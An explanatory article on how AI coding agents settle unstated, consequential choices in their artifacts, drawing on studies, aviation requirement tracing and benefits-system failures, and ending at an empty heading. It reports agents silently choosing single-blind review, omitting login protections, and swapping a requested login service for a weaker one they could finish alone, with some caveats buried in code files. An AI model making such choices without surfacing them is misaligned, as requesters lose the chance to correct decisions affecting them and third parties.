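# Consequential choices hidden in routine code, configurations and documents produced by AI agents

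## What is a routine artifact, and how does a choice get hidden in one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing its own steps. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, and stops when the model judges the task complete. It then delivers an artifact, which is a piece of finished work such as a code change, a configuration file, an analysis script or a report. The requester, the person or organisation the agent works for, has almost never specified every detail of the artifact. The agent decides the rest, and some of those decisions matter much more than a reader would guess from looking at the artifact.

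*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible example, invented to contrast the paper's own tool with ordinary coding agents. A programmer called Nikos is running an academic conference and has a basic web application to manage its papers. One page shows all the details of a paper, and Nikos asks a coding agent to add access control (rules about who may see what) to that page. The agent responds with a long plan in prose and pseudocode, which includes the sentence "Reviewer identities should be hidden from authors to ensure a blind review process." Nikos looks the plan over and approves it.

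That sentence describes single-blind review, in which reviewers can see who wrote a paper but authors don't learn who reviewed it. The usual alternative is double-blind review, which conferences adopt to hide authors' identities too, so that a famous name or university doesn't sway the verdict. Nikos would have wanted double-blind review. In the other branch of the scenario, a tool asks him whether to hide reviewers from authors, and the question reminds him of the double-blind option. When he sees only the plan, he doesn't notice that there was a choice or that the agent made it.

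This is an unstated choice, meaning that the artifact contains it, the request did not settle it, and nobody pointed it out. The sentence in the plan hardly counts as pointing it out, because it gives the outcome without the alternative. An unstated choice is consequential if the requester would plausibly have made it differently and a wrong choice would do significant harm. Nikos's case meets both conditions, and a later patch can't undo the harm once reviewers have seen the authors' names.

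### What the agent does and what comes back

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If told to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the underlying mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a request to use a tool or a final message. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

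A single turn can include hundreds of these tool calls. It ends with a message to the user, such as Bolin's one-line example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The main output is often the code the agent wrote or edited on the user's machine. The user may therefore get a large change with a short note, and has to look in the files for whatever the note leaves out.

In all of this, the agent is working as designed. Anthropic advises users to "Delegate, don't dictate", which means giving the agent context and direction, as they would a capable colleague, and trusting it with the details. A request that settled every detail would be about as long as the code, so there would be little point in delegating it. Nikos used something like the agent's planning mode, in which it proposes a plan before editing anything. With or without that mode, the agent normally decides when to stop. Anthropic's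 *Loop engineering* describes it as handing back "something it believes works", and leaves the checking to the user.

In software, the artifact usually arrives as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project (a parallel line of work) into another. It includes a written description, the results of automated checks, and a diff, which shows what changed in each file. Collaborators comment on the pull request, the author revises it, and someone merges it.

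A configuration file holds settings that a program reads when it runs, so that people can change its behaviour without changing its code. In Claude Code's configuration file, a user can list commands that the agent may run without asking. Adding a command to that list looks trivial in a diff, but from then on the agent runs that command without a person's approval.

A test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. If a function should return the unique elements of a list, a test might give it −2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and check that it returns −2, 4, 6.

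A pull request goes through code review before it is merged into the project. Google requires review by someone other than the author for almost every change. The author seeks a "looks good to me" from a colleague, which means that the code does what the author claims and that another engineer can understand it. To keep reviews from becoming a matter of taste, Google has reviewers defer to the author's approach, in design as well as function, unless an alternative would be easier to understand or work better. This is sensible between colleagues because the author has usually thought about the approach and can answer for it. When the author is an agent, reviewers who defer in the same way can approve choices that no person has considered.

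Even for code written by people, review did less than its users hoped. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft in 2012. Of the 873 programmers who answered their survey, 44% named finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. Yet only 78 of the 570 review comments they classified, or 14%, were about defects. Of those 78, 65 dealt with logical slips such as a wrong condition, and six with high-level problems. Managers also valued review for transparency, so that nobody could "secretly" change what the software does. Reviewers said that the hardest part was understanding the reason for a change, and some found the written description little help, since authors "can say they are doing one thing, while they are doing many more". The comments come from 200 discussion threads at one company, so the exact percentages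 may not hold elsewhere. Reviewers could also question the human authors in person, and often did.

### How the choice disappears

The double-blind option slipped past Nikos in four steps.

1. The request leaves a gap. "Add access control" is an underspecified request, an instruction that several materially different results would satisfy. It takes very little to produce one. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, uses the exercise of finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Should the function return the numbers or their positions? What should it return if no such pair exists?
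2. The agent fills the gap. It has to, because working code does one thing or the other. Wu points out that traditional development moved from requirements to design to implementation, and each move gave people an occasion to notice an ambiguity. A language model goes from the sentence to the code in one step.
3. The description omits the choice or buries it. Nikos's plan buried it. For an omission, take Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift*, in which a developer recounts asking an agent for a simple lint rule, an automatic check that flags suspicious code. The agent wrapped the rule in an elaborate filter that quietly dropped some of the findings. The developer found out only because an unfamiliar constant caught their eye as the code scrolled by.
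4. The approver accepts the whole. Approval covers the entire plan or the entire pull request, and objecting to one part means finding it first. One participant in the user study that accompanies the Nikos scenario, having to describe the finished feature from memory, admitted: "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

Nikos would have avoided the hidden choice if he had written "double-blind" in the request, if the agent had asked, if the plan had listed single-blind as one of two options, or if he had read more slowly.

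The second step now involves far more decisions than it did a few years ago, as Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Architecture Without Architects*. In 2022, AI coding tools completed single lines and had almost no effect on how a system fitted together. By 2024 they were editing several files at once, which indirectly set the boundaries between a program's parts. In 2025 came agents that could set up an entire project from one prompt, and by 2026 agents could make decisions across the whole of software architecture. A developer who types "a todo app with auth" now gets a database, a login system and a deployment method along with the to-do list. Konrad and colleagues observe that teams used to deliberate over such decisions for days, whereas an agent makes them all together in seconds and records no rationale. There is also more AI-written code, so people have less time to read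 each piece.

### Errors, unstated choices and sabotage

People often run together three things that call for different responses.

An error is a result that contradicts what the requester asked for or plainly meant. Kasibatla and colleagues had programmers build the access control feature, and one programmer wrote afterwards that unrelated users "can see nothing". But the code had no check on the address that served the PDF, so unrelated users could read the paper, a result nobody would defend once they knew of it.

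Code can work correctly and still contain a choice that the requester never stated. Another participant built a list from which conference administrators pick reviewers, and described who was eligible without mentioning any ranking. The code sorted the names alphabetically. This satisfied the request, but so would a ranking by expertise or workload. If busy administrators tend to pick from the top, people whose names begin with A will do more reviewing than people whose names begin with Z. Comparing the code with the stated policy is enough to find the missing PDF check, but no stated policy covers the order of the names, so someone has to ask the requester.

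Sabotage is defined by its purpose. A backdoor, for example, is a deliberately hidden function that gives someone access, or produces an effect, that the owner did not approve. The third of the four steps is different here, because whoever planted the function has a reason to make the description misleading.

Error, unstated choice and sabotage are not always easy to tell apart. The developer with the lint rule wanted broad detection and got narrow detection, so that case is closer to error than to unstated choice. Wu's main example is harder to classify. The request is for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token, and the generated code stores passwords using MD5, an old scrambling function that lets an attacker who steals the file test guesses very quickly. The request named no function, so this is technically an unstated choice, but almost any security engineer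 would call it an error, because they hold all such work to a standard that applies even when the request doesn't state it. A saboteur could also have written the same line, so a reviewer can't always tell from the code alone which of the three it is.

The artifact will pass its tests. Wu notes that a password stored with MD5 passes every functional test, and calls this kind of error "working-but-wrong". Passing tests rules out only the errors that somebody thought to check for, on the inputs they chose. A test written from Nikos's plan would check that authors cannot see their reviewers, and it would pass.

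Tests can miss plain errors too. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list without altering the original. A test that checks only the order of the result can run every line of the function and pass even if the function overwrites the original. If the tester copies the expected behaviour from faulty code, the test will preserve the fault. Agents now write many tests themselves, and the quality of those tests varies a lot. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined test code in agents' pull requests and found strong checks of the expected behaviour in 18% to 67% of new test files, depending on the agent.

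*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) tries to measure how often code that passes its visible tests fails to do what was intended. The researchers took 49 small programming problems, deleted some requirements from each prompt, and turned the deleted requirements into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, neither of them a current model, passed the visible tests more than 92% of the time. Among solutions that passed, an average of 54.5% for Sonnet and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 failed at least one hidden test. One prompt asked for the unique elements of a list but left out that they should be in ascending order, and every solution from either model that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. Another deleted requirement was to reverse any string that contains no letters, which nobody could have guessed, so the failure rates depend heavily on what the researchers chose to delete.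 Still, the visible tests did not distinguish the intended function from an unintended one.

A test can also contain an unstated choice. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a bug report for Django, a web framework, about a crash on an out-of-range year. The tests for the fix pass only if the code returns the exact text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions, so an agent that handles the bad year in another reasonable way fails.

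Human reviewers fairly often reject code that passes automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents built on models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have declined to merge roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some objections were about style, and others were that the change broke other code or did not fix the problem. The agents had one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and METR's figure of one half is already adjusted for this.

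## Where does implementation end and decision begin?

An agent can't usefully report every detail it settles, any more than a requester can specify them all. Somebody has to draw a line between the details an agent may settle alone and the choices the requester should hear about. Wu offers a precise definition to start from. An "implicit assumption" is a proposition that meets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
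2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt, but would produce meaningfully different code.

According to a footnote, the two versions are "meaningfully different" only if they differ in observable behaviour on at least one input that the prompt doesn't rule out.

Wu's main example is a login system that stores passwords with MD5 and returns a session token, a string that identifies a logged-in user on later visits. The generated code contains five implicit assumptions in fewer than a dozen lines.

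| Open question | What the code does | Another acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to protect stored passwords | Scrambles them with MD5 | Scrambles them with bcrypt, a deliberately slow function |
| What a session token contains | A random identifier, with no signature and no expiry date | A signed token that expires |
| What to do about failed logins | Raises a bare error after three attempts | Returns a structured error that other programs can interpret |
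| Where to keep sessions | In the program's memory | In a database |
| How to look things up | Scans the entries one by one | Uses an index |

Wu imagines a developer who reads through the five choices, accepts four and replaces MD5 with bcrypt. Another developer might also object to the token because it never expires, so anyone who copies it can use it for as long as the program keeps running. The definition covers all five choices but doesn't help either developer work out which ones matter.

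### Where the definition strains

The definition excludes some trivia. The name of a variable inside a function is never an implicit assumption, because renaming it doesn't change what the program does. But the wording of an error message does change the output, and so does returning an empty list instead of a special "nothing found" value. Under Wu's three conditions, both qualify as implicit assumptions, just as the choice of MD5 does. Wu's tool lists a program's assumptions for a developer to inspect and gives each one a severity, but severity doesn't affect what goes on the list. Serious choices can easily get lost there, because 86% of Wu's tasks involved an assumption about input checks and only 3% involved one about security.

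Choices that affect only speed cause a different problem. The login system accepts and rejects the same passwords with or without an index. A strict reading of the footnote excludes the fifth row of the table, yet Wu includes it.

Wu's second example, the function that finds two numbers with a given sum, is odder still. The generated code goes through the list once and remembers the numbers it has seen, while a simpler program would compare every pair. On a list of a million numbers, the first method takes about a million steps and the second takes up to 500 billion, a difference any user would notice. If exactly one pair fits, both methods find it, so the choice between them doesn't pass the test in Wu's footnote. If several pairs fit, the methods can return different ones. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5, the one-pass method stops at 2 and 3, while the pairwise method stops at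 1 and 4. The choice of method therefore passes Wu's test only because of a difference that few people would care about, and the difference in speed doesn't count.

Counting running time as observable behaviour could repair the test, but then nearly every edit would pass it, because almost any edit changes the running time a little.

Even MD5 is a less clear example than it seems. Wu correctly notes that MD5 and bcrypt produce different outputs for any password, but the login system returns a token instead, and a user who types the right password gets one either way. The difference is in a stored file, and it matters once a thief has a copy. "Observable" must therefore cover what the system stores as well as what it returns, and the possible observers must include an attacker. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the list longer again, because programs store many things that nobody will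 ever care about.

Wu's definition is best understood as a way to find choices that might deserve a person's attention. It covers places where the code could have been different and the requester had not said which version to build. Deciding which of these choices do deserve attention requires a further test of how consequential they are.

### What makes a choice consequential

There are four obvious things to ask about a candidate.

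*Can people reverse it?* This question needs separate answers for the code and its effects. As with Nikos's single-blind review, a patch can fix the code without undoing the harm. A team that replaces MD5 next month still can't recall a password file stolen this month.

Whether a choice is just an implementation detail depends partly on how far its effects reach. A variable name inside one function affects only the people who edit that function, but a database column's name can be hard to change because it affects every program that reads the column. Reach also depends on where the code runs. Keeping sessions in memory works well on a single server, but if the service grows to two, users who logged in through the first will appear logged out when the second handles their requests.

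Whether a choice counts as a decision depends partly on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. A slightly ugly date format does little harm, even if it is permanent and widespread.

*Would the requester have had a view?* Someone who doesn't care how a list is sorted loses nothing when the agent decides. But people often have no view on a mechanism and a strong view on its results. A shop owner who has never heard of MD5 has no preference between hash functions, but doesn't want thieves to read the customers' passwords. It is therefore better to ask whether the requester would object after hearing, in plain terms, what the choice leads to.

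Software architects have drawn a similar line for decades: they make the fundamental decisions about a system's structure and leave the rest to whoever writes the code. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers at a conference in Germany in July 2026. The group agreed that the amount of human checking should depend on how critical a decision is. One participant described criticality as the combination of uncertainty and cost of change, and nobody disagreed. Another would accept things without fully understanding them as long as the "blast radius" was more or less bounded. A third grew more nervous the closer the work came to production and a database with ten million users.

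This was a 90-minute conversation among people who had volunteered to talk about architecture, and twelve of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire were academics. It shows how thoughtful practitioners talk about the problem, but not that their criterion picks out the right decisions. "Cost of change" also misses part of what went wrong for Nikos, because his code was easy to change and the loss came from what happened before anybody changed it.

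Architects also have a standard way to record such decisions. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed lightweight decision records, which are short notes that state a design choice, its alternatives, the reasons and the consequences. As van Heesch and colleagues recount, others had already proposed fuller templates with explicit rationale and assumptions. Nygard's version became popular because it requires so little work. A team writes a short text file for each decision and keeps it under version control. However, short records handle complicated decisions less well.

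A record like this would probably have helped Nikos, because writing it would have meant naming the alternative that his plan left out. Participants in the discussion said drafting these records was one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI, but they wanted people to supply the judgement behind the decision.

Still, a decision gets recorded only if somebody recognises it as one. Nygard's method leaves this to the author, who is also the person most likely to regard the choice as obvious. If the author is an agent that assumed "blind review" means single-blind review, it will not record the choice because it did not notice making one.

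### Aviation's answer

In aviation, the people who write the software report anything in it that nobody asked for, and other people judge whether it is dangerous. This procedure appears in DO-178C, a guidance document for aircraft software that the standards body RTCA completed in 2011 and regulators recognised in 2013.

1. Engineers write requirements for the whole system and assign some of them to software. They also give the software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E carries no obligations under the document.
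2. Software developers turn the assigned requirements into more detailed ones, and those into code. They record which higher-level requirement each item comes from, so that a reader can follow the links in either direction.
3. Sometimes the developers introduce a requirement that doesn't trace directly to a higher-level one. They label it a *derived requirement* and write down why it exists.
4. They send it to the engineers responsible for the system as a whole, including those who carry out the safety assessment.
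5. Those engineers review it and respond.

Suppose a requirement calls for a display of the aircraft's airspeed. The sensor's readings jump about, so a developer decides to show the average of the last two seconds. This makes the display easier to read but delays it. Whether the delay matters depends on things the developer may not know, such as whether a warning system uses the same number. Under DO-178C, the developer only has to notice that the averaging has no parent requirement and pass it on.

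DO-178C made the steps that follow labelling a requirement as derived more explicit than they were in the previous edition, DO-178B. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for its own reviewers, says that much of the communication between software developers and system engineers was implicit under DO-178B, and that what developers had to hand over was "open to interpretation". DO-178C specified what they had to provide. The FAA also tells its reviewers to look for explicit feedback from the system engineers on derived requirements, so sending them the note is not enough. The new edition also sharpened the definition of a derived requirement to cover functions that go beyond what the higher-level requirements specify.

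NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain why the procedure needs this loop. *Explicate ’78* reconstructs the argument that DO-178C implies but never states. At Level D, the least demanding level that still carries obligations, the main argument has two premises: the detailed requirements faithfully refine the system's requirements, and the finished program satisfies the detailed requirements. Together these show that the program is correct, but they show that it is safe only if someone has separately checked that the requirements themselves are safe. DO-178C leaves that check to a safety process outside the document. Unless developers reported a derived requirement, the safety engineers would miss it, because it wasn't on the list they worked from. Developers must therefore report derived requirements even at Level D, where DO-178C otherwise requires much less.

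DO-178C also has a way to catch additions that no one labelled. Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may have no requirement behind it, and developers have to explain why it is there. This works for surplus code, but it wouldn't expose an unstated choice inside code that the tests do run, such as the two seconds in the airspeed example.

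One item in Wu's table, the handling of failed logins, has a close parallel in aviation. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends that developers list the errors they can foresee, such as a division by zero, decide how to handle each one, and write that decision into the requirements. Reviewers of the source code also look for such errors, but the FAA considers it better to decide how to handle them during design than in the code itself.

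Requesters might be able to borrow the procedure for AI agents. It is appealing because checking whether something has a parent takes only the request and the artifact, and an agent has both. The agent doesn't need to predict how anyone will feel or how much harm a choice could do. But the procedure depends on a detailed request. If the request is as short as "a todo app with auth", nearly everything in the artifact is derived, and the requester would get a list at least as long as Wu's.

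A vague parent requirement can also hide a choice. "Reviewer identities should be hidden from authors" seems to trace to "add access control", so a developer in a hurry might record the link and move on. The label is more reliable for spotting additions than for spotting a choice among several interpretations.

Aviation also has trouble with requirements. In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, a Boeing study for the FAA, DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) examined eight real scenarios and questioned experts. They traced the problems to four major root causes, one of which was incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements. The study doesn't measure how often derived requirements go unreported, but it shows that gaps persist in an industry that works hard to close them.

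### When programmers changed the law by accident

In public benefits, software has departed from parent documents that were long, detailed and legally binding. Citron's *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article, describes the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determines who qualifies for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and a newspaper report that Citron cites put the rate at up to 11,000 errors a month. Citron draws on release notes documenting the state's corrections, which would not include mistakes that nobody had yet found.

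Some of the rules had cruel effects. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another denied coverage to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Others mistakenly gave people benefits, such as the rule that gave food stamps to college students who didn't work the required twenty hours a week.

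Most of these are errors rather than unstated choices, because the law had already settled the question and the code contradicted it. Citron's argument applies to both kinds. A US agency that wants to make a rule affecting many people normally has to publish the proposal and take comments. The programmers had no authority to make rules and did not intend to make any. But a limit that the computer applies to every applicant works as a rule, and this one had skipped that procedure. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2020) attribute the wrong rules in benefits systems of this period mostly to mistake or inattention.

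Asking aviation's question would have caught several of them. The asset limit for cancer patients had no source in the law. Neither did a rule in California's system. According to a class action that Citron cites, that rule cancelled the Medicaid of more than 5,000 people for missing an annual renewal that no law required of them. Many benefits do need renewing every year, and a programmer who knows this might reasonably apply the requirement to everyone. If the programmers had been required to label every rule without a legal source and send it to the agency's lawyers, someone would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

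Caseworkers reviewed the systems' decisions and issued the final ones, but vast numbers of wrong decisions still went out. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. The caseworkers were also poorly placed to catch the errors because they saw individual applicants, not the rule.

A wrong rule could survive long after people had found it. Newspapers had reported the problem with the cancer patients' Medicaid by May 2005, but it wasn't corrected until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered false data to get the right results from the system, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults. Citron thinks Colorado was a worst case in scale but worries more about systems whose failures aren't dramatic enough for anyone to investigate.

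### A simple rule

Wu's definition finds the candidates, and the four questions about consequence say roughly which ones matter. A little arithmetic combines them.

Suppose an agent has settled a question that the request left open. It can flag the choice or leave it unmentioned. Let *p* be the probability that the requester, on considering the matter, would have chosen otherwise. Let *L* be the loss if that is so and the choice goes unnoticed. Leaving the choice unmentioned costs nothing when the requester would have agreed and costs *L* when they would not, so on average it costs *p* × *L*. Flagging the choice costs *c*, the value of the attention it takes up, whether or not the requester turns out to disagree. If a flag always leads the requester to put the choice right in time, the agent should flag it when

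*p* × *L* > *c*.

The requester's likely view affects *p*. Reversibility, reach and cost affect *L*, which covers both the harm done before anyone notices and the expense of changing things afterwards. If a flag leads to a correction only with probability *q*, the left-hand side becomes *q* × *p* × *L*, so flags that people tend to skim past are worth less.

The examples below apply the rule to three choices. All the numbers are illustrative, including the cost of a programmer's time, which is $60 an hour, or $1 a minute.

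| Choice | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *c* | Flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a variable inside one function | 0.4 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $1 | No |
| Form of the error after three failed logins | 0.25 | $12 | $3 | $2 | Yes |
| Deleting customer records after 30 days | 0.2 | $21,000 | $4,200 | $5 | Yes |

Programmers have strong opinions about names, so the variable name has the highest *p* of the three. But renaming the variable takes half a minute and reading the flag takes a full minute, so the agent shouldn't flag the choice even if it is certain that the requester would prefer another name.

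The data-retention period is the reverse. The requester probably agrees with 30 days, but could want a longer or shorter period, and the wrong choice could be very expensive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the requester needed the records for a year, perhaps for a legal dispute, and that losing them would cost $40,000. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the requester wanted them deleted after a week, and that keeping them longer carries an expected cost of $2,000 from possible leaks. The expected loss is 0.1 × $40,000 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $4,200, as shown in the table. Keeping data too long is the cheaper mistake here because somebody can still delete it. The average loss if the requester disagrees is $21,000 and a flag costs $5, so the agent should mention the retention period if there is at least a 1 in 4,200 chance that the requester would object.

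Rough guesses are good enough for these two choices. The retention period would still be worth flagging if the estimate for it were a hundred times too high. But for the login error, if *p* is 0.1 instead of 0.25, the expected loss falls to $1.20 and the flag is no longer worth $2. A typical program probably contains many cases like this one, where the rule is only as reliable as the estimates.

The table also oversimplifies the attention that flags take. At a minute each, 500 flags take more than eight hours, and people stop reading long before then. Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for confirmation so often that its user agrees without thinking, as people do with cookie banners. This is their interpretation of the discussion, and they didn't measure it. If they are right, each unnecessary flag also makes the requester less likely to read the next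 one, and *c* should include that effect.

### Why an agent can't easily know *p* and *L*

An agent's estimate of *p*, the probability that someone would disagree with its choice, tends to be least accurate where accuracy matters most. The agent fills a gap with whatever seems natural, and disagreement with a natural choice seems unlikely. If the model never generated the alternative, it has in effect set *p* to zero. Asking the same model how confident it is won't necessarily help, because it may miss the same alternative again.

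Much of what determines *p* is also missing from the request and the files. Participants in the architecture discussion pointed out that AI tools lack information about a team's skills, its strategic goals and its company's constraints. One participant had stopped giving agents one-line prompts because the agent "assumes things that I thought a different way". A long-standing colleague would know that the company had lost a lawsuit over deleted records, but an agent new to the project would have that information only if someone had written it down where the agent could find it.

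The requester has no view yet on some questions. Nikos thought of double-blind review only when something reminded him of it, so before then he had no preference for an agent to predict. The agent has to estimate how he would choose after thinking about it, which he could not have told anyone himself.

*L* is hard to estimate because it depends on what happens after the agent has finished. The same login code might run for an afternoon as a demonstration or for five years with real customers. The requester may not know which, since prototypes often stay in use. *L* also depends on how long a bad choice would go unnoticed, and in Colorado even a problem that newspapers had covered lasted nearly two years.

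*L* should also include losses to people other than the requester. The programmers who wrote Colorado's asset limit lost nothing by it, and the state may even have saved some money until the lawsuits began, but the patients were harmed. If *L* includes only what the requester stands to lose, an agent following the rule will stay silent about choices that seriously harm other people. An agent is even less likely to know about these people's losses, because they are not in the conversation.

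In aviation, programmers don't have to estimate *L*. Other engineers set the software's level in advance and assess each derived requirement as it arrives. A requester with no safety department could do a crude version of this by listing the kinds of choice that always need a flag, such as those that delete data, move money or decide who can see what. The agent would then only have to recognise the kind of choice, which is much easier than estimating the damage. Such a list would have included both the retention period and the single-blind review. It would have left out the alphabetical order in the conference system's list of reviewers, because hardly anyone would think to include the sorting of names.

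## What do coding agents decide without being asked?

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build the same web application twelve times in all, six times in the Python framework FastAPI and six in the JavaScript framework Next.js. The prompts described features such as login, file uploads and an administrator's area, but left most security details open. They then ran 33 scripted tests on each application, 25 for stated requirements and 8 for protections that the prompts had not mentioned.

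Claude Code used bcrypt to store passwords in all six of its sessions. Codex always used PBKDF2 or scrypt, which come with the programming language. All three functions are deliberately slow, and a security reviewer could approve any of them. Each choice is a *defensible default*, an answer that a competent person might also have given to a question the request left open. No session used MD5, the weak function in Wu's example.

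Other defaults are harder to defend. None of the twelve applications limited login attempts, and only three rejected the one-letter password "a". Although the last prompt asked the agents to prepare the application for production, both agents left a full machine-readable description of the version built with FastAPI open to anyone. Leaving out these protections does not contradict the request, but many requesters would object if they knew.

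The prompts required the application to accept only CSV and JSON files, but in two of Claude Code's three Next.js sessions it accepted a program file ending in .exe. This was a plain mistake, and nothing suggests that the agent had decided to allow other file types.

A *departure from the request* also contradicts what the requester asked for, but here the agent considers or sees the requested thing and chooses to build something else. Tests can catch mistakes and many departures, but they rarely catch defaults. The code scanners that Ong and Vikati ran found nothing in any of the twelve applications.

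The experiment ran three sessions per combination, so it can show a habit, such as Claude Code's use of bcrypt, but not a precise rate. It also covers only code. An agent that runs commands on live systems may be left to decide which object to act on, as in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026).

### From a prompt to an architecture

Konrad and colleagues study larger choices, such as which database a program uses and how its parts fit together. They surveyed six tools and identified five mechanisms by which agents come to make these choices.

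1. *Model selection.* Different models write differently structured code, so a developer who picks another model from a menu changes the design as well.
2. *Task decomposition.* Some agents split a job among sub-agents and give each its own files. The split then determines the boundaries between the program's parts.
3. *Default configuration.* A team can write rules for the agent in a file such as AGENTS.md. Without such rules, the agent falls back on the patterns in its training data.
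4. *Scaffolding and autonomous generation.* Whoever writes a project template makes the main design choices in advance. An agent that works without a template makes them all itself, as with the to-do app.
5. *Integration protocols.* Some tools connect programs to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Older ones write each connection into the code, which ties the program to the platform that generated it.

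The agent makes only some of these decisions. The developer picks the model and can write the rules file, though probably without thinking of either as a design decision.

To illustrate the effect of a prompt, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build three versions of a customer-service chatbot.

| What the prompt asked for | Main parts of the result | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
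| Answers to product questions from a list of FAQs | A web server, a FAQ loader and a chat handler | 141 | 2 |
| Structured answers with an intent, a confidence and entities, checked against a schema | A web server, a validator, a retry mechanism and a fallback answer | 472 | 4 |
| An agent that can search a knowledge base, look up accounts and pass customers to a human | A web server, a list of tools, a loop that calls them and a database | 827 | 6 |

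Konrad and colleagues ran each prompt once, with one tool, and call the result "illustration, not experimental proof". The increase from 141 to 827 lines is also a poor measure of what the agent decided unasked, because the three prompts were for different tasks, and a chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that reads from a list. They accept that their prompts carried expectations about architecture, and suggest repeating the exercise with prompts that prescribe as little as possible.

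The agent made unstated choices in the details of the code. All three versions use the web framework Express, which none of the prompts mentioned. The third version stores its state in SQLite, a small database kept in a single file, and its loop stops after ten rounds. Someone running a real help desk would want to know what happens to a customer whose problem needs an eleventh round, but the prompt gave the agent no reason to mention it.

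Larger projects contain more choices of this kind, and not all of them affect what the program does. Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, used the coding tool Cursor to generate ten projects averaging about 17,000 lines each. The projects scored 91% on a manual check of whether their features worked. Two automatic analysers reported 1,305 and 3,193 design issues, such as duplicated code and overlong functions, which don't affect the requester now but make later changes slower. The totals depend heavily on the analyser, since the two had only 133 issues in common.

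### Which tools agents pick

In a more systematic study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code open-ended prompts that named no product. They ran the prompts in four small starter projects, covering 20 kinds of tool. With three models and three runs of each, they collected 2,430 responses and could identify a main choice in 2,073 of them.

In some categories, Claude Code nearly always picked the same tool. For running a project's tests automatically, it picked GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 responses, and for payments it picked Stripe in 64 of 70. It always picked Vercel to host JavaScript projects. Other categories had no clear winner. The number of usable responses per category ranged from 55 to 171. On average, 76% of rephrased requests led to the same pick.

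The survey's figures describe Claude Code's preferences both when a developer asks for a recommendation and when the agent chooses a tool unasked. A developer who writes "i need a database, what should i use" reads the answer as a recommendation, but one who writes "Add user authentication" may never look at which login library the agent installed. In 136 responses, about 6% of the total, Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead of settling on a tool, most often about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and background jobs.

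Most of these picks are defensible. Stripe, for example, is an ordinary payment system. But the survey can't show that Stripe was the best choice for the project, because a model might pick a tool for its quality or because the tool is common in its training data. The survey also relied on Claude Code to extract the choices from its own responses. Ong and Vikati publish as Amplifying, which sells private benchmarks to makers of developer tools, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that agents' choices matter.

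Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the prompts in mid-2026 with two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and collected 810 responses from each. The newer models wrote the feature themselves instead of picking a product much more often than the three older models did. Custom code accounted for 20.5% of choices by Opus 4.8 and 21.4% by Fable 5, compared with 11% to 14% for the older models.

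The largest change was in caching, which means storing results temporarily so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, but Fable 5 did in 16 of 28 responses. Like login sessions kept in memory, a custom cache works well until the service runs as several copies, which can then give users different answers. Fable 5 left a note about this with all 16 caches and named the product Redis as the later replacement. Across all categories, it named a replacement for about a third of its custom builds, either in the code or in the summary. The requester sees a note in the summary but will miss one in the code unless somebody reads that file.

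Some of the notes also give the reason for the choice. In one project, Fable 5 decided against the login service Supabase because it "needs an account and API keys only you can create", and built a login that runs in the visitor's browser instead. That works for a demonstration, but it can't protect anything valuable because visitors control their own browsers. The agent chose a login it could finish without help, but a requester with five minutes to open an account might have preferred Supabase.

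### Could the defaults reinforce themselves?

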